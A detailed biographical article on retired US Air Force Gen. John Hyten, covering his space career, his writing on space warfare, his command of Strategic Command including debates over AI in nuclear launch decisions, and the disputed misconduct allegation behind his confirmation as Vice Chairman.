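# Gen. John Hyten: a career from Air Force space engineering to Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs

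## How did Hyten rise from engineer to head of Air Force Space Command?

John E. Hyten is a retired United States Air Force general who made his career in military space and finished as the country's second-highest-ranking officer. He led Air Force Space Command from August 2014 to October 2016, then US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, from November 2016 to November 2019. He next served as Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the senior officers who advise the president and the secretary of defense, and retired on 19 November 2021. The Department of War's official record, *Retired General John E. Hyten*, lists twenty-three assignments, and the U.S. Air Force's *General John E. Hyten* gives the same dates for them.

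Acquisition is the work of specifying, developing and buying weapons and other military systems. Acquisition officers deal with contractors, budgets and test schedules, and may never use the finished product. Operations is the work of running those systems, which for a satellite means sending it commands from a console on the ground. Hyten worked in acquisition for nearly twelve years before holding an operational post, and returned to it as a general.

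The list also mixes service commands with combatant commands. The services (the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and so on) recruit people, train them and buy their equipment, while combatant commands direct wars, using forces drawn from several services. Air Force Space Command was a service command that trained and equipped the Air Force's space forces until the US Space Force was created in December 2019. According to the text that Air Force Space Command (2016) prepared for a speech by Hyten that April, its commander's job was to "organize, train and equip". The crews then carried out missions for Strategic Command, which directed military space operations until 2019. Most space crews work from their home base, so an operator could move from one chain of command to the other without relocating.

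### From software to satellites, 1981–2014

Hyten grew up in Huntsville, Alabama, where his father worked on the Saturn V moon rocket. He attended Harvard on an Air Force scholarship and graduated in 1981 with a degree in engineering and applied sciences. He owed the Air Force four years of service and planned to leave afterward for the space industry. He spent those years at Gunter Air Force Base in Alabama, working in configuration management, which means tracking the approved version of a system and every change made to it.

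Hyten stayed in the Air Force because he had the chance to work on space weapons. In December 1985 he moved to the Space Defense Programs Office in Los Angeles, the Air Force's anti-satellite office, where he ran the software development branch and later the engineering and acquisition division. The Air Force's anti-satellite weapon was a missile launched at altitude from an F-15 fighter to destroy a satellite by colliding with it. It had hit an American satellite in a test earlier that year. Decades later, at Harvard's Kennedy Forum, Hyten recalled being "on a program back in 1985" when the United States shot a satellite down (U.S. Strategic Command, *John F. Kennedy, Jr. Forum*, transcript, 2018), but according to his service record he joined the office after that test.

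Hyten continued to work on such weapons for several years. From August 1989 he advised the Army in Huntsville on its own anti-satellite interceptor, which was never fielded. In July 1990 he became deputy for engineering in an office of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defence programme that President Reagan had started. He then spent two years at the Pentagon with the Air Force's acquisition chief. He wrote speeches and analysed systems there, and afterwards worked as a program element monitor, the staff officer who oversees a particular line of the defence budget and defends it against proposed cuts.

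Hyten moved into operations in July 1994, after a year at staff college. He became a mission director for US Space Command at Cheyenne Mountain, the command centre inside a mountain in Colorado, where he led a shift that watched for missile launches and tracked objects in orbit. (US Space Command was a combatant command, separate from the Air Force Space Command that Hyten later led.) In August 1996 he took his first command, the 6th Space Operations Squadron in Nebraska, which flew military weather satellites.

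Hyten spent most of the next five years on a fellowship at the University of Illinois and in two Pentagon staff jobs. In the second job, from 2001, he headed the Air Force staff's division for "space control", the Pentagon's term for keeping its own freedom of action in space and, if ordered, denying it to an enemy. He returned to command in July 2004, leading the 595th Space Group at Schriever Air Force Base in Colorado. The group tested space systems and developed tactics for them. In April 2005 he took over the 50th Space Wing at the same base, where the wing's crews operated the GPS satellites, among others. Halfway through that command, from May to October 2006, he deployed to Southwest Asia as director of space forces for the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. The director advises the regional air commander on how satellites can support the campaign and arranges that support.

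Hyten became a brigadier general in October 2007, while he was director of requirements at Air Force Space Command. Requirements define what a future system must be able to do, before the service acquires it. He returned to acquisition from February 2010 to May 2012, as the Pentagon official in charge of space acquisition and then of Air Force space programmes. He then went back to Colorado as the command's vice commander, with a third star.

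In March 2013 the Pentagon announced a plan for Hyten, then vice commander of Air Force Space Command, to exchange posts with Lt. Gen. Susan Helms, who led the Fourteenth Air Force and Strategic Command's space component. Senator Claire McCaskill of Missouri put a hold on Helms's nomination because Helms had overturned an officer's conviction for sexual assault. The administration withdrew the nomination, Helms retired, and Hyten remained vice commander. In April 2014 the Senate confirmed him as a full general and as head of Air Force Space Command. He took over that August, just under seven years after becoming a brigadier general.

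### The papers on war in space

Hyten had first published on the subject fourteen years earlier. He wrote *A sea of peace or a theater of war* (2000) for the arms control programme at Illinois and published an updated version in an Air Force journal in 2002. The title borrows from President Kennedy, who said in 1962 that American pre-eminence would help decide whether space became a sea of peace or a theater of war.

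Hyten argued that conflict in space is inevitable but war there is avoidable. By conflict he meant ordinary disputes, such as those already under way over satellite positions and radio frequencies. Both were running short in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above one spot on Earth. When an Indonesian company and a Chinese-linked operator both claimed the slot at 134 degrees east, the Indonesian company's transmissions jammed the other operator's satellite. Hyten asked the company about it in 1998. A spokesperson conceded that testing might have interrupted the rival's broadcasts, denied any intent, and said ownership of the slot was still unsettled.

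Hyten thought American policy was unhelpful because foreign governments could interpret it however they liked. In 1997 the Clinton administration let the Army fire a powerful laser at an orbiting Air Force satellite. At almost the same time, it vetoed funding for three programmes that might have led to space weapons, including the interceptor on which Hyten had advised.

His alternative starts from the idea that space is a commons, open to every nation like the high seas. A country at war may need "space superiority", the ability to use space while denying it to the enemy, but it should hold it only during the fighting and then restore full access for everyone. Destroying satellites would make that hard, so Hyten preferred temporary effects, such as jamming. He also wanted negotiated "rules of the road" and a revived National Space Council under the vice president to coordinate the policy.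 He saw weapons based in orbit as a last resort, but thought the country should develop and test them while putting off any decision to deploy them.

The essay leaves a tension in this position unresolved, because Hyten also wrote that the United States could not afford to let another country deploy a space-based weapon first. To prevent that while waiting for a clear need, a government has to bring its own weapons close to readiness, and a rival watching the tests has little reason to believe that deployment is still undecided. Hyten was more prescient in warning that if the Air Force failed to look after space properly, Congress might create a separate space service before anyone had worked out what it was for.

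The 2004 article "Moral and Ethical Decisions Regarding Space Warfare", which Hyten wrote with Robert Uy, is narrower and better argued. It defines a space weapon as anything on the ground or in orbit that can attack or disable a satellite, or anything in orbit that can strike the Earth. By that definition, Iraq used space weapons in 2003 when it tried to jam GPS signals. American aircraft destroyed all six jammers, one of them with a GPS-guided bomb.

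Hyten and Uy based their case on what commanders do without such weapons. In 1999, NATO wanted Serbia's satellite broadcasts off the air and bombed a ground station near Ivanjica, unable to know whether civilians were there. A group of lawyers later cited the strike in a war-crimes complaint. In Baghdad in March 2003, a Predator drone hit a television dish near a school with a missile, but Iraqi television stayed on the air because the regime had built spare links. The Air Force was about to test a ground-based jammer, the Counter Communication System, that could temporarily interrupt a satellite link. Hyten and Uy asked whether, if the jammer worked, it would really be more moral to make the commander use a bomb.

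The argument is hard to fault as a defence of jammers, though Hyten and Uy admitted that the jammer might fail too. It settles less of the wider dispute than the title suggests. Their main opponent, Lt. Col. Bruce DeBlois, had argued in 1998 for keeping space a sanctuary from weapons through treaties, less reliance on a few critical satellites, hiding and protecting those satellites, and holding the ability to build weapons in reserve. Hyten and Uy replied that treaties restrain only states that reason as the United States does, and that the country most dependent on space would give up the most by signing. They thought the dependence was too deep to undo, since commercial operators had carried over 80 per cent of the satellite communications that American forces needed in Iraq. But DeBlois had also written that if weapons had to come, the less provocative ground-based ones should come first,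 so the two sides were not far apart on the jammer.

They differed over what would follow it. Hyten and Uy wrote that one step would "not necessarily" lead to lethal weapons in orbit, and they offered tests for each later step: effects should be temporary where possible, and a weapon should go into orbit only if nothing on the ground could meet the threat. The results would depend on who applied the tests. In *Weapons in Space?*, the arms control analyst Michael Krepon called weapons in space "a radical and reckless option". As evidence of where the Air Force was heading, he cited a declaration by Gen. Lance Lord, then head of Air Force Space Command, that it must "establish and maintain space superiority". Hyten had directed Lord's advisory staff until July 2004.

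When the moderator at Harvard brought the article up in 2018, Hyten groaned that a colonel should be careful what he writes. In 2004 he had defined a weapon as a device with a certain capability, and a treaty could at least try to list such devices. Now he argued that it depended on use. He asked the moderator, who drives an Audi, whether the car was a weapon. It is in the wrong hands, and so is a satellite, because anything with a sensor and the ability to manoeuvre can ram its neighbour. Hyten's off-the-cuff estimate was that 90 per cent of the American, Russian and Chinese satellites in orbit could do this. On that view, a ban on hardware would have to cover nearly everything in orbit or miss most of the danger, so rules about conduct make more sense. CISAC's *Deterrence in space key to U.S. security* records that he called for "international norms of behavior in space" in a talk at Stanford,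 also as head of Strategic Command.

Hyten's dislike of lasting damage did not change, and by 2018 he was explaining it in terms of debris. He told the Harvard audience that fragments from the American test of 1985 fell out of low orbit in about a decade, while those from a Chinese test in 2007, at a higher altitude, would stay up for more than a century. "So I don't want weapons that create debris", he said, adding that people looked at him as if he were crazy. If an enemy attacked American satellites, he would probably advise hitting back somewhere other than space. He still wanted to be able to deny space to an adversary, but without creating debris.

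### Air Force Space Command, 2014–2016

As head of the command, Hyten put much of his effort into persuading people that satellites needed defending. He told defence reporters in April 2015 that the military has to prepare both for the threats it can already see and for "the threats that may be coming" (Garamone, 2015, *AF will defend, boost space assets*). At an Air Force Association symposium, he called it "irresponsible not to recognize the threats" in orbit, but insisted that any fight there would be an extension of a conflict on Earth (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *War in Space*). He told a breakfast audience in Washington that Gettysburg was a terrible sight in July 1863 but is now one of the most beautiful places in the world. Wreckage from a battle in orbit, he warned, would remain: "a hundred years from now, it's still there" (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Avoiding a Space War*).

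Hyten thought the command's satellite crews were not ready for an attack. In an April 2016 speech, he described them as "essentially satellite maintainers" who had not been trained for one. New operators spent about a year on a crew and then moved to an office job for the rest of their tour, so the people running GPS were 23 years old on average. When a satellite had a problem, their first steps were to put it into safe mode, a protective state that suspends its normal work, and to phone an engineer.

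Hyten's remedy was the Space Mission Force, a command-wide plan he set out in a white paper. SpaceNews reported that the paper, dated 29 June 2016, was released on 15 July after more than a year of planning. Each unit was to split its operators into two sets of crews, with one running satellites for Strategic Command while the other trained, swapping every four months. Air Force Space Command prescribed exercises against a "thinking adversary", played by specialists who imitate an enemy's equipment and tactics. Instructors were to push crews past their limits, "perhaps even to mission failure", and then analyze the mistakes in a debrief. Each crew had to pass an assessment as a team, under the most likely and most dangerous forms of attack, before returning to duty.

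Hyten got no extra people for the second set of crews, so he broke up the daytime office staff and sent them back to the consoles. The 50th Space Wing, his old command, went first, at the start of 2016. By April, in the command's own assessment of the change, he was reporting new tactics and better use of the wing's weapons specialists. He also listed problems: the simulators could not yet produce a realistic attack, the quality of the training varied, and nobody knew how the change would affect civilian staff and contractors.

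Later evidence suggests that the shortage of people was the weak point. *Assessing the Readiness of Contractor-Provided Space Operations Capabilities* (Rosello, Mane and Emslie, 2022) recommended that personnel reports account for the manpower needed to support the Space Mission Force. After the Space Force had taken over, Stuart Pettis, a former chief of training at Hyten's command, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that finding time for advanced training was still a problem because day-to-day operations kept the crews "fully employed".

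The Space Force has since introduced its own rotation, which still takes crews off the console to train them for combat. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a crew spends 105 days on operations, then 21 and 42 days in two phases of preparation. Crews therefore spend five-eighths of the cycle on operations, compared with the half that Hyten had planned.

Hyten's other project concerned the satellites themselves and the organisations that run them. At Schriever, the command had opened an experimental centre, the Joint Interagency Combined Space Operations Center, where military and intelligence specialists practised responding to attacks on satellites. It had one permanent staff member, and the most useful tool in its first round of experiments was a set of whiteboards from Home Depot. Hyten mainly concluded from the centre's work that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies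 did not work together closely enough to keep up with the threats.

That conclusion fed into the Space Enterprise Vision, which Hyten announced on 12 April 2016. The vision came out of a study the command had commissioned in 2015, with help from the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. The command had always planned each type of satellite separately, using a measure called "functional availability", which meant estimating when the current satellite would wear out and having its replacement ready by then. This method didn't account for attacks on satellites. Hyten wanted to replace it with "resilience capacity". The U.S. Air Force's *Hyten announces Space Enterprise Vision* (2016) explains this as how well space forces can respond to known threats, and how fast they can adapt to new ones, while still delivering their services to troops. The measure would apply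 to all the systems together, so planners could compensate for a vulnerable satellite with a defence elsewhere. It also implied replacing satellites more often, which was difficult when a major programme took nine years to field.

The command did not publicly explain how to calculate resilience capacity. Hyten presented the Vision in a classified session, and the public message, reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Vision for the Future of Space*, was mostly a diagnosis that "we don't have a resilient enterprise". Six months later, in October 2016, he left the command to take over Strategic Command. The Vision's name did not last long. In a talk published by the Mitchell Institute (2021), Col. Deanna Burt of the 50th Space Wing credited Hyten with the idea and said it was "now known as the Space Warfighting Construct".

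## What did Hyten do and argue as commander of US nuclear forces?

Hyten became commander of US Strategic Command in November 2016, after years in which it had assigned missions to his satellite crews. The command, based at Offutt Air Force Base near Omaha, Nebraska, controls the American nuclear "triad" of submarines, bombers and land-based missiles. Hyten was also responsible for missile defence, electronic warfare, long-range conventional strikes and military space operations, according to his written Senate testimony of February 2019, *Statement of John E. Hyten, Commander, United States Strategic Command*. He was responsible for cyber warfare too until it moved to a separate command in 2018. Space operations were also moving towards a separate command. Hyten told the Senate Armed Services Committee in March 2018 that the country would have a space force "some day" but that the time was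 not right, according to the transcript, *Hearing to Receive Testimony on United States Strategic Command* (2018).

### Advising the president

Combatant commanders normally direct an operation and leave subordinate commanders for air, land and sea to carry it out. Hyten told a Harvard audience in November 2018 that he could not delegate the nuclear mission this way because the president would want advice from him personally, so he had to be reachable at every moment. He said that had once meant taking backpacks of equipment everywhere, but now a small phone was enough.

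If an attack came, the president would confer with Hyten, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the secretaries of state and defense. Hyten's staff would prepare options, some of them non-nuclear, and he would explain them and recommend one, but only the president could decide. Hyten thought the hardest part was explaining very complicated options in plain English over the telephone. According to U.S. Strategic Command's transcript, he had learned from meetings with the president that using too many acronyms made things "not very pleasant for me".

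Someone first has to establish that there is an attack. Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch and send an alert. Alerts are frequent because so many countries fire small rockets. Hyten said in a Breaking Defense interview, *STRATCOM's Hyten On B-21, Columbia Class, NC3* (2018), that his first thought was always "is it valid?" People at the radars and warning centres check that the sensors are working and the launch is real. The head of Northern Command then judges whether the missile threatens North America, while Hyten's staff consider American forces and allies elsewhere.

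Defense Secretary Jim Mattis was at Offutt to watch a nuclear exercise in September 2017 when North Korea fired a missile over Japan. He and Hyten went to the command centre and followed the missile from launch to splashdown. Mattis asked his staff why everybody couldn't have such a complete picture. The conditions were favourable, though, because there was only one missile, and it came from a country the United States was already watching closely.

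### The illegal-order answer

That autumn President Trump was trading threats with North Korea, and people had begun to ask whether anyone could stop him from ordering a nuclear strike. On 18 November Hyten joined a panel on nuclear weapons in Canada. The moderator, Steve Clemons of *The Atlantic*, said that Gen. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, had implied to a Senate committee that a commander could push back. Clemons asked whether Hyten had thought about that conversation.

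In the transcript of Halifax International Security Forum's *Nukes* (2017), Hyten said he had thought about what he would do if the president gave him an illegal order to use nuclear weapons. "We're not stupid people", he said. He would tell the president that the order was illegal, the president would ask what would be legal, and Hyten would offer a mix of other options. He called this "not that complicated". He had received training in the law of armed conflict every year for 36 years, and for twenty of them the standard lesson was the My Lai massacre, in which American soldiers murdered Vietnamese villagers. He said that anyone who carries out an unlawful order can go to prison for life, and that this applies to nuclear weapons as much as to small arms.

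Insinna (2017), in *Head of US nuke operations would push back on illegal launch order*, reported this as a promise to refuse, which is a fair reading. But the words "You say no" came from Clemons, and Hyten answered by describing how he expected the conversation to go. He didn't say what would happen if the president insisted.

The safeguard is also narrower than the headlines suggested. Hyten said he would apply the legal principles of necessity, distinction (between military targets and civilians), proportionality and the avoidance of unnecessary suffering. Each requires judgement about a particular attack, perhaps within minutes. They would rule out destroying a city for revenge, but might not rule out a reckless attack on a missile base, where the military purpose is plain and lawyers could argue over the other principles. Hyten also could not easily have objected to an order because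 it meant striking first, since the United States had never ruled out using nuclear weapons first, as he confirmed to the Senate four months later. If an order is lawful but a terrible idea, the commander can only advise against it.

### Rebuilding nuclear command and control

Hyten's advice, and any order that followed it, would travel through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, communications links, procedures and people that warn the president of an attack and carry orders to the weapons. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025). The Trump administration concluded in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of nuclear policy, that too many officials shared responsibility for these systems.

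Mattis gave much of the job to Hyten. In August 2018 Hyten told an intelligence conference in Omaha that he would be responsible for running the existing network, specifying what its replacement must do, and making the parts work together. He argued in the speech, *USSTRATCOM at DoDIIS Worldwide Conference* (2018), that nobody would care more about the network than the commander who depended on it. Control of the budget and purchasing went to Ellen Lord, the under secretary of defense for acquisition.

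Hyten had wanted this arrangement. "I'm not an acquisition person", he told reporters at a roundtable that month, according to a transcript from U.S. Strategic Command (2018). He had once been an acquisition officer, but he was describing his current job, and he didn't want a warfighting command to become a buying organisation. Mattis formalised the arrangement on 3 October 2018, and Hyten began setting up an NC3 Enterprise Center at Offutt to do the design work. The drawback was that Hyten could set the requirements but depended on others to find the money and manage the contracts.

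Much of what he had inherited dated from the 1960s, including thousands of miles of copper cable buried across the middle of the country. Hyten said its age made it secure from cyberattack, and an adversary didn't know where the cable ran. It would eventually fall apart, but he thought it could last another 10 to 15 years, "maybe even 20". He said he didn't know whether the country should then lay thousands of miles of new copper.

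Replacing old analogue equipment with digital systems would make the network faster and easier to maintain, but would also expose it to attacks that the old equipment had escaped. Hyten spent months asking companies and government-funded research centres how to keep the channels open under such an attack (Machi 2019, *STRATCOM Seeking Aid From Industry to Protect Next NC3 System*). The Congressional Budget Office expected the modernisation to cost $77 billion over ten years (Klare 2020, *'Skynet' Revisited*).

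### Artificial intelligence and the decision to launch

A new network raised the question of how much of its work software should do. Hyten had already discussed AI and defence with Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, at a forum in Halifax in 2017. He later called the discussion one of his most intimidating moments as a speaker. *Tap young talent on looming security issues, Google executive urges* (National Observer, 2017) reports that Schmidt told the forum AI would matter greatly to governments and listed technology that needs no human control among the security issues ahead.

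In April 2018, just after sending the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs his requirements for the next nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system, Hyten told Breaking Defense that AI could "play an important part" in it. But he said nuclear operations need people "at critical points", because there can be no mistakes and somebody has to check.

He gave his fullest answer at Harvard that November. A student, Jackson Grigsby, worried that faster missiles and better AI would push the United States or its adversaries into an automated response, and asked whether a human would always make the decision. Hyten said the moderator in Canada had asked him and Schmidt the same question. He said AI can help in the nuclear mission, but "What it can never do is pull the trigger." A human has to do that, after deciding from everything "he or she sees, feels, understands" that the response is needed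 now. Hyten said no machine could take over that decision, "even with full AI capabilities". He saw a significant role for AI in every part of military operations, including helping to run a campaign faster and more efficiently, but said only the president could decide to start a war, above all a nuclear one. The United States had mechanisms to help its leaders decide well, he said, and those "can never change". He told Grigsby he would have to ask Russia, China and North Korea about their own positions.

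Hyten's answer set two different limits on AI. The first was that AI must never pull the trigger, which would still allow it to do everything that comes before. The second was that it can never "be involved with the fundamental decision" to start a war, which would surely exclude software used to warn a president of an attack or rank the possible responses. He didn't say which limit he meant to apply to such software.

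Earlier in the evening he had played down the time pressure behind the student's question. He said that only a mass attack from Russia would leave a president with just minutes to decide. In every other case there was "lots of time", because enough American weapons would survive to strike back overwhelmingly. He had listened several times to the tape of an exercise that included Ash Carter, Mattis's predecessor. Carter told the president at least ten times that he didn't have to decide yet and could call someone to find out what was going on.

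This is a large exception because a mass Russian attack is the main danger the force exists to deter. Hyten also said that evening that the triad would let the United States respond no matter how an enemy attacked. If so, the United States could still retaliate after a mass attack, but it would have only those minutes to launch its silo-based missiles before they were hit.

Nine months later two specialists in nuclear deterrence, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that time was running out in more cases than that. They wrote in *America Needs a Dead Hand*, a 2019 article listed under Air University's name on a military education site, that a president would have about 30 minutes' warning of a land-based missile and 15 of one launched from a submarine. A hypersonic cruise missile might allow six minutes. Stealthy cruise missiles could arrive with little warning and destroy parts of the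 command network before anyone gave an order.

They proposed that the president decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. An AI system would then detect an attack, choose the matching response and direct the forces to carry it out. The title refers to Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand". According to *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), if Perimeter found signs of a nuclear explosion and no surviving leadership, three officers in a bunker were to launch rockets that would transmit the order to fire. The proposed American system would go further by acting on its own assessment of incoming weapons, possibly before any had landed.

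Lowther and McGiffin set out three alternatives. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, attack pre-emptively when it saw an enemy preparing to strike, or station missiles close enough to put its rivals under the same time pressure. They admitted that AI was "no panacea" and that a machine cannot learn from practice rounds of nuclear war as it can with the game of Go. Lowther (2019) later wrote in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* that their article's provocative title was meant to attract readers, and that most of the response was critical.

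Hyten wanted a person to look at the situation and decide that a response "is now required". Their plan fails that test. It arguably keeps a human in charge, since the president chooses every response beforehand, but the president would make that choice months earlier, without seeing the situation. Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, answered "No. We do not" when asked about the idea that the country needed such a system.

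The political scientist Michael Horowitz told Field that speed matters less to a country that can always retaliate, which is close to Hyten's own reasoning. Lowther and McGiffin countered that waiting means accepting many American deaths, possibly including the president's. Hyten's reasoning depends on the president being alive and able to call others for more information before deciding. Hyten told reporters in 2018 that the government had plans for losing its leaders, but that he could not discuss them. An automated launch system would be a drastic solution to that problem, and a single false alarm could trigger a fatal launch.

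In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Horowitz feared that "the Petrov of the future doesn't use his judgment", because people tend to trust automated systems. Field cites an experiment with pilots who said they would never act on an automated fire warning without other evidence, but did so in the simulator and afterwards remembered corroborating evidence that had never existed. Horowitz added that designers would have to train a warning system entirely on simulated data, because no country has ever fired nuclear missiles at another.

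This is a problem for Hyten's rule as well as for an automatic launcher. Klare argued that humans might keep the final authority while machines assessed the enemy's intentions and narrowed the list of responses. A president who picks from three options still makes a real choice, but whoever or whatever discarded ten others has already made part of the decision. Shanahan has since extended the argument beyond the nuclear network to intelligence software and language models used elsewhere in government, which could influence what reaches the president, perhaps without anyone in the conversation knowing. He wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

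Hyten's best reply, from April 2018, was about people at critical points. It puts human checks at the radar and the warning centre as well as at the end of the chain. But the pilots were a human check too, so the checkers would need independent evidence, enough time to use it, and knowledge of where the information came from. Tracing the source was about to get harder. By April 2020 Hyten, then Vice Chairman, was calling NC3 "intertwined" with a new project to link sensors and combat units across all the services, though he said some nuclear elements had to stay separate. Klare took this to mean that automation built for conventional war would enter nuclear command. Hyten had said only that the two networks would share parts and inform each other, but that is enough for an error in one to reach the other.

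US policy has stayed close to Hyten's position. In November 2024, President Biden and China's Xi Jinping made a non-binding agreement that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In March 2025, Gen. Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told senators that the command would use AI to speed up decision-making but keep the AI subordinate to human authority.

### Forces, treaties and hypersonic weapons

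Hyten was confident that a president could wait because the US had the triad, and he wanted to keep all three parts and replace their existing systems. Submarines on patrol are almost impossible to find. Bombers can take off in a crisis and turn back if the president changes his mind. The 400 land-based missiles can respond fastest, and an enemy would have to use most of its arsenal to destroy them in their silos. Hyten put the peak cost of modernisation at 6.4 per cent of the defence budget. He told those who wanted to save money by dropping one part that the way to save was to "change the threat" by negotiating lower numbers with Russia.

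He also backed a new low-yield warhead for submarine missiles, which was more contentious. Hyten believed that Russia planned to use a small nuclear weapon if it was losing a conventional war. Only aircraft carried American low-yield weapons, and they might arrive too late or not get through. He told the Senate Armed Services Committee, borrowing a phrase from Henry Kissinger, that a president without a suitable reply might face a choice of "surrender or suicide". The Navy would replace some higher-yield warheads with the new ones, so the total would not rise.

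Senator Jack Reed of Rhode Island doubted that the exchange would end if the United States answered one small weapon with another, since Russia could then fire a second. Hyten argued that the low-yield warhead would discourage Russia from firing at all, but Reed was asking what would happen if it didn't. At Harvard, Hyten said he hated the "escalation ladder", the theory of war as a series of rising steps, and told his staff to bring him options that got the country off it. He never explained in public how a low-yield strike would do that. The warhead was in production by February 2019.

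Hyten supported arms control as well as new weapons. He endorsed New START, the treaty that then limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, and valued its inspections at least as much as its limits. The inspections prevented surprises by letting American experts examine Russian weapons up close, and he didn't mind Russia inspecting American weapons in return. He wanted future talks to cover everything, including Russia's shorter-range weapons, which the treaty didn't count and which he put at up to 2,000 in his 2019 testimony. He preferred to start with two countries and add others later, because common interests are easier to find that way. But he accepted Trump's decision to leave a separate treaty on intermediate-range missiles, because Russia had been violating it for years and China had never joined.

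Hypersonic weapons worried Hyten chiefly because they were hard to see. The kind he described launches like a ballistic missile, then drops towards the Earth and glides to its target at very high speed, manoeuvring on the way. Existing sensors could lose track of it. Hyten told senators in March 2018 that the United States had no defence against such a weapon except the threat of retaliation, and a country can't retaliate until it knows who fired. He therefore wanted a network of satellites in low orbit to follow these missiles and trace them back to their source, and he put that ahead of building interceptors. The Air Force had asked for $42 million in its 2019 budget to begin work on the satellites with the Missile Defense Agency. Hyten also supported American hypersonic weapons, but with conventional warheads, so that the United States could hit distant targets quickly without using nuclear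 weapons.

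## What did Hyten do as Vice Chairman, and why was the confirmation disputed?

President Trump nominated Hyten as Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in April 2019. The nomination brought into public view an accusation by Col. Kathryn Spletstoser, an Army officer who had worked for Hyten at Strategic Command. She directed the Commander's Action Group, a staff of about eight, and often travelled with him. She alleged nine incidents of sexual misconduct between February 2017 and February 2018, according to Britzky's *US government to pay out $975,000 to settle civil sexual assault case*.

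The most serious allegation concerned the night of 2 December 2017, after a defence conference in Simi Valley, California. Spletstoser said that Hyten came to her hotel room, restrained her, kissed her against her will and rubbed himself against her. Hyten denied every allegation under oath. "Nothing happened ever", he told the Senate Armed Services Committee in July 2019, adding that he had never been to her room on any trip (*Hearing to Consider the Nomination of General John E. Hyten*, 2019).

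### The investigation and the Senate vote

The Air Force Office of Special Investigations, the service's criminal investigators, investigated the allegations. Heather Wilson, who had ordered the inquiry as Secretary of the Air Force, told the committee that 53 investigators had interviewed 63 people in three countries and 14 states and reviewed more than 196,000 emails and 152 travel records. Earlier that month, a military official had put the number of witnesses at 53, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon finds no evidence of sexual misconduct by STRATCOM head* (2019).

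The investigators collected evidence but did not decide whether Hyten was guilty. A redacted report that the Air Force released that August said they were "unable to find indications of an unprofessional relationship" in electronic records or interviews (Task & Purpose, *Investigation finds no evidence backing up sexual assault claims against nominee*). Gen. Mike Holmes, the head of Air Combat Command, who had to decide whether the case should go further, found too little evidence to bring charges or recommend administrative action (Air Force Times, *OSI found no proof of ‘unprofessional relationship’ in Hyten sexual assault investigation*, 2019). Spletstoser objected that the released version was incomplete and asked the Air Force to publish the full file, including 1,350 pages of exhibits and Hyten's interview.

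Much of the case in Hyten's favour rested on how closely his staff watched him. As commander of the nuclear forces he had guards whose job was to keep him in sight, and he told senators that none of those interviewed had seen anything like what Spletstoser described. He also said that DNA testing had found nothing connected to him. The phone evidence was weaker because, according to Senator Tammy Duckworth of Illinois, upgrades had wiped both officers' phones and left investigators only a couple of months of text messages. All the emails survived. Hyten said he hadn't known about the wipe and assumed it was part of a routine update.

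A separate Army inquiry had found that Spletstoser was a "toxic" leader who mistreated subordinates, and she lost her post in early 2018. Hyten told the committee that she had since made 34 other accusations against him and members of his command, none of which investigators substantiated. Hyten's supporters could read this history as a motive for a false allegation. Spletstoser told investigators that Hyten "was determined to crush her" during the Army inquiry.

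The committee held five closed sessions, heard sworn testimony from both officers, and then questioned Hyten in public on 30 July 2019. Wilson said Hyten had been "falsely accused", though she thought Spletstoser might sincerely believe her account. Senator Martha McSally of Arizona, who had disclosed earlier that year that she had been sexually assaulted in the military, called him innocent. Senator Doug Jones of Alabama, a Democrat and former prosecutor, also supported Hyten and said he had reached the same conclusions as Wilson.

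Other senators were less certain. Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii agreed that the committee had seen no corroborating evidence, but said this did not necessarily make the accusations untrue. Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut thought serious factual questions remained and wanted more of the committee's work made public. Duckworth was troubled by Hyten's vague answers about preventing sexual assault across the military. He had said he would need to consult experts, and she asked why he had no ideas of his own after ten years of concern about the problem.

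Senator Joni Ernst of Iowa objected to how Hyten had handled Spletstoser's conduct, regardless of whether the assault had happened. Several people had warned him about Spletstoser's treatment of her staff, yet in November 2017 he ranked her first among the command's 71 colonels. He kept recommending her for other posts after the Army inquiry began. Ernst also saw a conflict of interest in his decision to keep that inquiry inside his own command.

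Hyten accepted responsibility for missing the problem. He said toxic leaders look brilliant to their bosses, and that he had mistaken the complaints for objections to an Army officer's rough language. Once the inquiry started, he had promised not to treat the officer differently until he had firm evidence. That promise explains the recommendations better than it explains the earlier delay, since he had spoken to her only about her language and had never counselled her in writing.

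The committee approved the nomination by 20 votes to 7 on 31 July (Leone 2019, *Senate Committee Approves Hyten as Joint Chiefs Vice Chair*), and the full Senate confirmed Hyten by 75 to 22 on 26 September. Cotton said in a speech that day that independent investigations had "debunked" the attacks on Hyten (Cotton 2019, *Confirmation of General John E. Hyten*). His claim went further than the Air Force's finding that the evidence could not support a charge. The Senate's vote did not legally settle the allegation.

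### The lawsuit

Spletstoser sued Hyten on 25 November 2019, four days after he took office. The government and Hyten asked the court to dismiss the case under the Feres doctrine, a 1950 Supreme Court rule that bars service members from suing the government for injuries that arise from activity "incident to service". The district judge refused, and the defendants appealed.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Spletstoser on 11 August 2022. In *Spletstoser v. Hyten*, Rawlinson (2022) considered where the alleged assault took place, whether Spletstoser was on duty, whether she was there because of a benefit reserved for service members, and what she was doing at the time. She was on active duty but getting ready for bed in a hotel that anyone could book. The court saw no military purpose that the alleged assault could have served.

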